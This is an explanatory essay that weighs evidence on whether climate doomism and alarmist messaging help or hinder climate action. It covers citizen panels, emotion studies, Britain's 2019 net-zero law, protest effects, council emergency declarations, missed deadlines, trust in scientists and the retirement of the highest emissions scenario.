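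By the last round, 16 members were more pessimistic about Britain's chances than when they started, and 9 were more optimistic. One said of the government's plan, "You realise it's nowhere near enough". The numbers are too small to prove much, because a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time if each of the 25 had been equally likely to move either way. The members also influenced one another, so their changes of view were not independent.

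Most of them decided that only the government could drive the change, by helping people and, if necessary, forcing them. But they also decided that it wouldn't, because voters would punish it and businesses would lobby against it. Many doubted that voting or writing to their MP would change this. So they turned to community energy schemes, local food and their own carbon footprints, although they had already concluded that individual action would not be enough.

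These people still wanted to act, but pessimism turned them towards small and local acts. Michael Dowd's followers in the "post-doom" movement did much the same. Whether this counts as less action depends on what one thinks works. Anyone who believes that government policy matters most will see it as a loss.

Members who had already changed their lives, for example by buying an electric car or a heat pump, or who had sat on an earlier climate panel, were more likely than the others to start out pessimistic.

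*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reports on the emotions of 418 British adults who had taken part in the 63-country experiment on climate messages. After reading a message and answering the main questions, they rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100. Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. Together, the emotions did not predict how many pages people finished in the tree-planting task.

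The paper's title is stronger than its data support. Ten more points of fear was associated with about 1.2 more points of policy support out of 100, and ten more points of dread with about 1.6 fewer. If both rose by ten, as they easily might in a frightened person, support would fall by only 0.3 points. Gradidge and colleagues also tested ten emotions against three outcomes. Three of those 30 tests were significant, when one or two would be expected to be significant by chance.

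The questions were about feelings in general, so participants could have been reporting emotions unrelated to climate change. The emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the differences in policy support. Neither helplessness nor hope predicted support for policy, which may be the most relevant result, though the title leaves it out. It fits badly with both the idea that despair turns people against climate action and the idea that hope wins them over.

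Other studies have looked specifically at feelings about climate change. Gradidge and colleagues cite research in which people who were more distressed about climate change campaigned more, and a study in which people who felt helpless and isolated may have acted less. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a growing number of studies linking climate anxiety to engagement, but warns that intense anxiety can paralyse people. The findings are hard to combine because, as *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* points out, researchers define climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently.

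Lohani, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, asked 566 people about nearly 60 ways of coping with climate change and found that the answers fell into nine groups. Doom, the feeling that the problem is too big for anyone's efforts to matter, was separate from apathy, which is closer to not caring or not believing. The researchers class both as unhelpful for climate action but write that the link to action needs more research.

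### Why the cause can run either way

If pollsters found that people who think it is too late do less about the climate, there would be at least three possible explanations. Despair might have made them stop. People who never intended to do anything might use "it's too late" as a convenient excuse. Or something else, such as depression or distrust of politicians, might cause both the belief and the inaction.

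The mix of people who agree with the statement can also produce a correlation by itself. Take 1,000 people, of whom 500 are worried about the climate and 500 are not. Suppose that 40% of the worried do something about it, that 10% of the unconcerned do, and that thinking it is too late has no effect on anyone. (These numbers are invented.) If 150 people say it is too late, the result depends on who they are:

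| People who say it is too late | Share of them who act | Share of everyone else who act |
|---|---|---|
| 50 worried, 100 unconcerned | 20% | 26% |
| 100 worried, 50 unconcerned | 30% | 24% |

A newspaper would be wrong to report from the first row that doomism makes people apathetic, or from the second that despair motivates them to act.

The British panel suggests another possibility, that people who get involved lose hope because they learn how much remains to be done. This could hide a discouraging effect of despair on activism. If despair made activists a little less active, they might still do far more than the average person, and a survey would then show more activity among people who despair.

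Following the same people over time helps show the effects of their feelings, but only if those feelings change. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* measured young Australians' distress twice, a year apart, and the average score barely changed, from 18.8 to 18.2. Although 91% were worried, 71.5% did not believe that their own actions were making a difference.

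In all 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2021 and 2026, fewer people now say that individuals like them would be failing future generations if they did not act. The share fell by 7 to 29 percentage points. Ipsos attributes this to exhaustion and a growing sense of powerlessness. It might equally reflect higher energy bills, or people's reasonable conclusion that governments matter more than individuals.

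### Trust in climate scientists

Scientists in general still have a good deal of public trust, though critics of alarming forecasts often warn that they will lose it. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 and found an average trust of about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues analyzed the same survey and found slightly lower trust in climate scientists, at about 3.5. A single survey can't show whether trust is rising or falling, or why.

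Gallup, the American polling company, asks every year whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. In 2026, 32% of Americans said that it does, down from 41% in 2025 and the lowest share since 2006, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). A record 44% said the news plays the problem down, but 71% of Republicans said the news exaggerates it.

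The share of people who see exaggeration has not grown, which suggests that years of alarming headlines have not worn out the public's patience. But Leiserowitz and colleagues report that 39% of Americans now hear about global warming in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57%. People may complain less about exaggeration because they come across less of it.

The clearest evidence of any damage to credibility still comes from experiments and is small, such as the finding that the words "climate emergency" made a news story less credible. To learn whether failed or exaggerated forecasts reduce trust in scientists, researchers would have to question the same people before and after such a forecast became news.

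The retirement of the most extreme emissions scenario may offer a rough test of how such changes affect trust in climate scientists. Leiserowitz and colleagues finished their interviews on 26 April 2026, three weeks before Trump posted that the UN's climate projections had been wrong. If later surveys find lower trust, his post might be one reason, though the record heat and high energy prices of the same months would make its effect hard to isolate.

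## Whether alarm has helped or harmed climate policy

Experiments and surveys can show how warnings affect what people think, but it is harder to find out whether they change laws, because each law has many causes and passes only once. Defenders of alarm credit it with the protests of 2018–19 and the climate policies that followed. Critics say it drives activists to despair, breeds cynicism or weakens scientists' authority.

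### The case for fear

David Wallace-Wells made the best-known case for alarm in "Time to Panic", a *New York Times* essay of February 2019. He argued that the facts are alarming, so a calm account of them misleads people. He thought complacency was a much bigger political problem than fatalism, and that fear had changed policy before.

Polls still support him on complacency, since more Americans think warming is mostly natural than think it is too late to act. His historical argument is weaker. One of his examples was Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which opens with an imaginary town where the birds have died. Ten years later the United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT, but farmers could switch to other pesticides. *Merchants of Certainty*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, points out that earlier environmental treaties and bans mostly covered small volumes of chemicals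 with easy substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87%.

Wallace-Wells was writing as the school strikes spread. Greta Thunberg, the Swedish teenager who started them, had just told world leaders, "I don't want your hope, I want you to panic." The climate scientist Peter Kalmus likewise said in Inside Climate News' *‘Doomism’ or Reality?* that fear and panic "have a very useful function". In April 2022 he joined more than 1,000 researchers in protests under the slogan "1.5 is dead, climate revolution now!" He rejects the label "doomer" for people who are frightened but still working for change.

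Some young people understood the slogan differently. Alaina Wood, a sustainability scientist who makes climate videos, said at least a dozen children and teenagers a day were asking her whether the world would end within ten years.

### Britain in 2019

Britain is the example that supporters of protest cite most often. Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in London for about ten days in April 2019, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. Within ten weeks, Parliament had declared a climate emergency and Britain had a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The full sequence makes the protests look less decisive:

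| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | The Climate Change Act requires an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 |
| April 2018 | The climate minister, Claire Perry, says the government will seek advice on a tougher target after the IPCC's report on 1.5°C |
| August 2018 | Thunberg begins her strike |
| 15 October 2018 | The government formally asks its advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, for that advice |
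| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion launches |
| April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion blocks parts of London |
| 1 May 2019 | MPs approve a Labour motion declaring an emergency, without a vote |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 27 June 2019 | The new target becomes law |

The UK government announced a review of its 2050 emissions target before Greta Thunberg's first strike, and it commissioned advice from the Committee on Climate Change two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The committee also gave ministers a practical reason to accept a net-zero target. It estimated that net zero would cost 1 to 2% of national income a year by 2050, the same range Parliament had accepted for the weaker target in 2008.

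The emergency motion is easier to credit to the protesters. Extinction Rebellion had demanded an emergency declaration, and the environment secretary, Michael Gove, met its activists the day before the debate. But the motion was not binding, and the movement wanted net zero by 2025, not 2050.

Protest may still have made it easier to pass Britain's net zero law. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion, and a prime minister facing a calmer public might have listened to him. In June 2019, a then-record 27% of Britons told YouGov that the environment was among the country's three most important issues. The Commons passed the target after about 90 minutes of debate, without a vote.

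The change in public mood had several possible causes. *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?* (Harvey-Scholes, 2019) lists the IPCC report, the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion and a David Attenborough documentary that the BBC broadcast during the April protests.

In 2017, Sweden adopted a legal framework for net zero by 2045, more than a year before Thunberg began protesting outside its parliament. In 2020, China announced a target for 2060 without mass protests. Governments can therefore set such targets without pressure from street protests, though this doesn't show that Britain would have done so without it in 2019. Showing that the protests were decisive would require evidence that they changed ministers' minds. Britain normally opens its cabinet papers after 20 years, so such evidence may appear around 2040.

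### What protest does to opinion

Researchers have tested more directly how protests affect the public. In Germany, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared survey respondents who happened to be interviewed just before climate protests with those interviewed just after. Concern about climate change was about 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards. Marc Fabel and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many people in each German district joined the school strikes, and found that the Green party gained more votes where more people had taken part. This is the best evidence that the strikes affected politics as well as opinion.

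Disruptive protest has a more mixed record. In a 2022 survey that Michael Mann helped to run, about 46% of American respondents said that disruptive tactics, such as blocking traffic and damaging art, lowered their support for action on climate change, and 13% said that they raised it. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff also found that extreme tactics made people identify less with the protesters and support their movement less.

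Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 Britons before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that campaigns against new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil.

These findings are compatible, because people can dislike protesters and still come to think that a moderate group has a point. Asking people how a protest changed their minds is also less reliable than measuring their views before and after it. But the gains are only one to three percentage points, and the studies tested protests, which combine frightening claims with crowds, road blocks and news coverage, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from alarm.

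### What followed emergency declarations

The Australian city of Darebin declared the first climate emergency in December 2016. More than 2,300 jurisdictions in 40 countries have followed, according to *Beyond the words*, an account of research in the state of Victoria on the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration. In Britain, over 600 councils covering about 96% of the population have declared one, according to the site's *UK* page.

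The IPCC's 2018 report prompted many climate emergency declarations, though it never uses the word "emergency" for the climate. For *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (2021), Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser interviewed 16 academics, officials and campaigners about declarations in London. They found that the declarations served as statements of intent, political gestures and ways to stimulate local action, often all at once.

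Most declarations promised something specific. Harvey-Scholes read 237 from British authorities:

| What the declaration did | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| Started work on an action plan or report | 89% |
| Set a date for cutting emissions to zero, or close to it | 67% |
| Promised to work with local people | 65% |
| Asked the national government for action, powers or money | 57% |

Most of the dates were 2030, though some councils meant only their own buildings and vehicles. In the 114 council areas with figures, those sources generally account for less than 5% of emissions. Eliminating those emissions would barely reduce the local total, which helps explain why so many councils asked the government for help.

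Of the 39 councils in Victoria that declared a climate emergency, 34 produced a plan, though most of the plans covered justice and biodiversity in less depth than emissions and adaptation. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) reports a wider comparison that used a language model to search more than 90 of the state's policy documents. Councils that had declared an emergency showed more signs of an emergency approach. The researchers conclude that declarations influence policy and go "beyond symbolic politics".

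That conclusion is too strong, because greener councils are more likely to declare an emergency. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency*, an analysis of 300 declarations, found that earlier environmental work by the council was among the most common motives. The study of policy documents also measured the content of councils' documents, not their emissions.

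One comparison that does include emissions, *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* by the British campaign group Carbon Copy, reports that emissions per person fell by 9.3% between 2017 and 2019 in British areas aiming for net zero by 2030, and by 5.9% in areas aiming for 2050. The group says that it cannot prove cause and effect. A causal link is unlikely because the first British council declared an emergency only in November 2018. If councils' own emissions were at most 5% of their area's total, councils would have had to eliminate at least two-thirds of them in about a year to produce the 3.4-point gap by cutting these alone. It is more likely that areas whose emissions were already falling fast felt able to choose an earlier date.

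A fair test would compare councils that declared a climate emergency with similar ones that narrowly voted against doing so, and follow both for several years. No published study appears to have done this for emissions.

National declarations have an even weaker record. Canada backed the expansion of an oil pipeline the day after declaring an emergency in June 2019, according to *Mapping the movement for climate change and health in England*. Local councils can't noticeably change the planet's temperature, but they can prepare residents for floods and heat. Even so, a speaker at a panel discussion reported by the London School of Economics (LSE) said that fewer than 12% of declarations mention adapting to climate change.

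### Whether doomism serves the oil industry

Michael Mann supports urgent warnings but thinks doomist ones help opponents of climate action. Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, argue that doomism does so by convincing would-be campaigners that their cause is hopeless and by turning activists against climate scientists. For instance, users of X accuse Mann and Katharine Hayhoe of selling "hopium".

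The two scientists also say that "bots and trolls" have carefully encouraged the quarrel. Mann had earlier told Inside Climate News that fossil fuel interests have "weaponized doomism" because they want campaigners "on the sidelines, not the frontlines".

Oil companies have a plausible motive to spread doomism, since they gain if their critics give up for any reason. But Mann and Hotez quote hostile posts by real people and cite no document or study that traces doomist messages to a company or government. Internal papers from the oil industry show companies casting doubt on climate science, which is a different tactic. Thomas Marlow and colleagues looked for automated accounts in millions of tweets about climate change from 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Bots produced about a quarter of the tweets on a typical day. They were most common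 in posts that attacked climate science and rare in posts that supported action.

There is evidence of automated denial but not, so far, of organised doomism. Mann and Hotez themselves offer a simpler explanation, that extreme claims spread quickly online and people can make money from them.

Their definition of doomism is also too broad. They accuse James Hansen and the British scientist Kevin Anderson of "soft doomism", the belief that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming. They describe 1.5°C of warming as catastrophic and say that the world can still avoid it. UNEP now says that it can't, and even the lowest of the new emissions scenarios needs huge removals of carbon dioxide to return to 1.5°C. Their definition would therefore also apply to the people who designed those scenarios.

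Calling 1.5°C catastrophic also undermines Mann's best argument. In 2022, after one of the IPCC's authors said it was "now or never", Mann objected that the phrase implied a threshold at 1.5°C beyond which the game was over, and wrote that "this game will never be over."

To prove the charge, Mann and Hotez would need evidence that someone paid for or coordinated doomist messages, and that people who saw them stopped campaigning. The second part matters more because doomism could drive people out of politics whether or not anyone planned it. Surveys so far show only weak and conflicting correlations between doomism and political disengagement.

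### Deadlines that pass

Shinichiro Asayama, Mike Hulme and three colleagues warned in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019 that setting a climate deadline is dangerous. They were responding to talk of having "12 years" to act after the IPCC's 2018 report. In their view, a deadline turns a problem that people must manage indefinitely into one they either solve or fail to solve by a fixed date. If the date passes without an obvious catastrophe, people may become cynical about the next warning. If people still believe in the deadline as it approaches, they may accept rash measures, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight.

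Some politicians now use the first argument against climate policy itself. In September 2026, North Northamptonshire Council, which the right-wing party Reform UK runs, prepared to scrap its climate emergency declaration. *Reform council proposes scrapping climate emergency declaration* (Barber, 2026) reports that councillor Leon Gibbs objected to declaring an emergency while working towards a target 24 years away. Newcastle-under-Lyme had revoked its declaration in July, according to *Council calls off climate emergency declaration* (Lepone, 2026).

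Gibbs has identified a real oddity, but his party opposed net zero anyway, so this is poor evidence that the word "emergency" turned anyone against climate policy. Money was also a factor. Lepone (2026), in *Council to axe net zero agenda in bid to save £2m*, reports that one Reform-led council expected to save more than £2 million by abandoning its net-zero programme, which, if the figure is right, was more than symbolic.

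Past deadlines offer a rough test of the cynicism argument. In October 2009, newspapers reported a speech by the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, under headlines about 50 days to save the world. The deadline was the UN summit in Copenhagen, which ended without a binding treaty. The following March, 48% of Americans told Gallup that the news exaggerated global warming, the highest share in its surveys. That fits the argument, but the share had already reached 41% before the summit. Hackers had also published climate scientists' emails in November 2009, and critics presented them as evidence of fraud. US unemployment was also close to 10%.

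The share has since fallen to 32%, despite many more missed dates. A better test would be to question the same people before and after a deadline they had heard of. Researchers will have a good chance to do this in 2030, when the "12 years" run out.

Fears about rash measures have mostly not come true so far. Howarth and colleagues contrast climate emergency declarations with the COVID-19 pandemic, when national governments suspended people's freedoms. The climate declarations came from small local bodies, often at the request of protesters, and gave nobody new powers. In the United States, campaigners urged Joe Biden to declare a national climate emergency so that he could restrict oil exports, but he never declared one. Trump declared a national *energy* emergency on his first day back in office in 2025, to speed up fossil fuel projects. He didn't need the climate movement's example to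 do this, but his declaration illustrates Hulme's point that leaders decide what emergency powers are for.

Emergency language could also backfire among people who distrust their government. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which people partly choose what to believe, because bad news is unpleasant. In the model, people who trust their government to respond sensibly have more reason to face the bad news. People who distrust it are more likely to avoid the news, because they would suffer the worry without getting a good policy. Stronger words would then have little effect on a public that expects its government to fail. The model shows that this reasoning is consistent, but not that it describes real voters.

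### Whether overclaiming costs scientists their authority

*Merchants of Certainty* makes the broadest case against alarm. Its title plays on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed how industry-funded scientists had manufactured uncertainty. The essay argues that climate advocates then made the opposite mistake. Uncertainty had once been a reason to cut emissions, much as it is a reason to buy insurance, but advocates came to treat it as a form of denial.

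Asterisk gives three main examples. The first is the use of fixed limits, such as 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide or 1.5°C, as if danger began there. The second is the treatment of RCP8.5 as business as usual. The third is extreme event attribution, the work Friederike Otto's group does on particular heatwaves and floods. The essay traces the rise of attribution partly to a 2012 workshop in La Jolla, California, where scientists and lawyers discussed suing oil companies as governments had sued tobacco companies.

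The charge about RCP8.5 is the strongest. AEI, a conservative American think tank, adds that US government assessments presented about 4.3°C of warming as the current path and about 2.7°C as what successful policy would achieve. The world is now heading for a little more than 2.7°C, so a reader of those assessments would have been badly misled about the baseline.

The charge about attribution is weaker. The essay complains that researchers said warming had made an Indian heatwave 30 times more likely, although it had made it only about one degree hotter. Both can be true. Suppose that the hottest spell of each year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.93°C, and that today's heatwave has a 1% chance, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above average. In a climate 1°C cooler, the same temperature would be further out:

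2.33 + 1 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 3.4 standard deviations

The chance of that is about 1 in 3,000, 30 times lower than 1 in 100. The larger number makes a better headline, but a farm worker who can't survive above a certain temperature needs to know how often that temperature will occur, so a good report gives both.

The essay also overclaims a little when it says the IPCC found no major global shifts in hurricanes or drought. In 2021 the IPCC concluded that the share of tropical cyclones reaching the strongest categories had probably increased worldwide, and that warming had worsened some kinds of drought in some regions.

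Its central claim is that all this has cost scientists authority, but it says only that trust "shows signs of decline" and gives no figures. The best long series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether they have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest:

| Year | Share with confidence in scientists |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 76% |
| 2019 | 86% |
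| April 2020 | 87% |
| 2023 | 73% |
| 2024 | 76% |

Confidence in scientists rose in the period of the "12 years" warning, the school strikes and "Time to Panic". It fell, mostly among Republicans, during the pandemic, when scientists were advising on lockdowns and vaccines. The survey question covers all scientists, so it could miss a fall in trust in climate researchers alone. Still, the timing suggests that climate alarm was not the main cause of the decline. To show otherwise, critics would have to find people who noticed a particular exaggeration and then trusted scientists less than similar people who hadn't noticed it.

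The essay also concedes that the activism around 1.5°C "arguably, worked". Biden adopted the goal, and in 2022 his party passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law. But Democrats sold the law as a way to lower prices, and needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a senator from a coal state. Republicans repealed much of its support for clean energy in 2025. Alarm may have helped put the law on the agenda, but it didn't build enough support outside one party to protect it.

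### What to do once the highest scenario has gone

When scientists dropped the most extreme emissions scenario in 2026, Trump and Germany's AfD treated it as a reason to do less. In *Doomsday Climate Scenarios Were Wrong. That Doesn’t Help Europe*, Bordoff and Kaufman (2026), energy policy researchers at Columbia University, wrote that the reassessments instead strengthen the case for rapid action.

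It isn't obvious that they do. A government deciding whether to cut emissions should ask how much harm the next tenth of a degree would do, and that is usually smaller when total warming is lower. Suppose again that harm rises with the square of warming. The table shows what a country gains by preventing the last tenth of a degree on three paths:

| Expected warming by 2100 | Harm prevented by one tenth of a degree less |
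|---|---|
| 4.7°C (the old top scenario) | 4.7² − 4.6² = 0.93 |
| 3.5°C (average of older scenarios without climate policy) | 3.5² − 3.4² = 0.69 |
| 2.9°C (current policies) | 2.9² − 2.8² = 0.57 |

Someone who used to expect 4.7°C of warming should now value avoiding each tenth of a degree about 39% less, and someone who expected 3.5°C about 17% less. On this reasoning alone, the lower forecast somewhat weakens the case for action.

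The case for cutting emissions grows stronger only if the cost of cutting them has fallen by more than the benefit, as it has for electricity. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s. Cheap clean energy is one of the reasons the designers gave for dropping the old scenario, so it lowers both the benefit and the cost of action. The balance is less clear for steel, aviation and heating.

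The lower projection is also a flawed reason to repeal climate policy, because the figure of 2.9°C assumes that governments keep their current policies. The new top scenario shows where repeal could lead. The European Commission (2026) called the change a sign of real progress but said that urgent, sustained action was still essential. It added that clean energy would reduce Europe's dependence on imported fuel, a benefit that doesn't depend on any climate scenario.

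Wallace-Wells has also adjusted his message. In September 2026 he and Zeke Hausfather wrote in the *New York Times* that the outlook had improved but that the risks were still too high for complacency. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, explains that the world could still reach 4°C with a roll of sixes on the "climate dice". The chance of rolling two sixes is 1 in 36, or 2.8%, which is close to his estimate of about a 3% chance of 4°C by 2100 under current policies.

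In *Fool Us Once*, Roger Pielke (2026) called the article apocalyptic and accused it of using the new scenarios to smuggle RCP8.5 back into the debate. He was right to object to the article calling the scenarios "forecasts". But Hausfather's 3% comes from uncertainty about how the climate will respond, not from the coal use that made RCP8.5 implausible.

The Trump administration has proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 from the latest US National Climate Assessment, the report that much American planning relies on. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, calls this a serious mistake. Leaving the assessment unchanged would also be a mistake, since engineers might keep planning for 4°C or more of warming this century as the expected outcome. The government could instead relabel the results by level of warming and drop the dates. A city could then still look up how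 4°C of warming would affect its drains, and how likely that much warming is.
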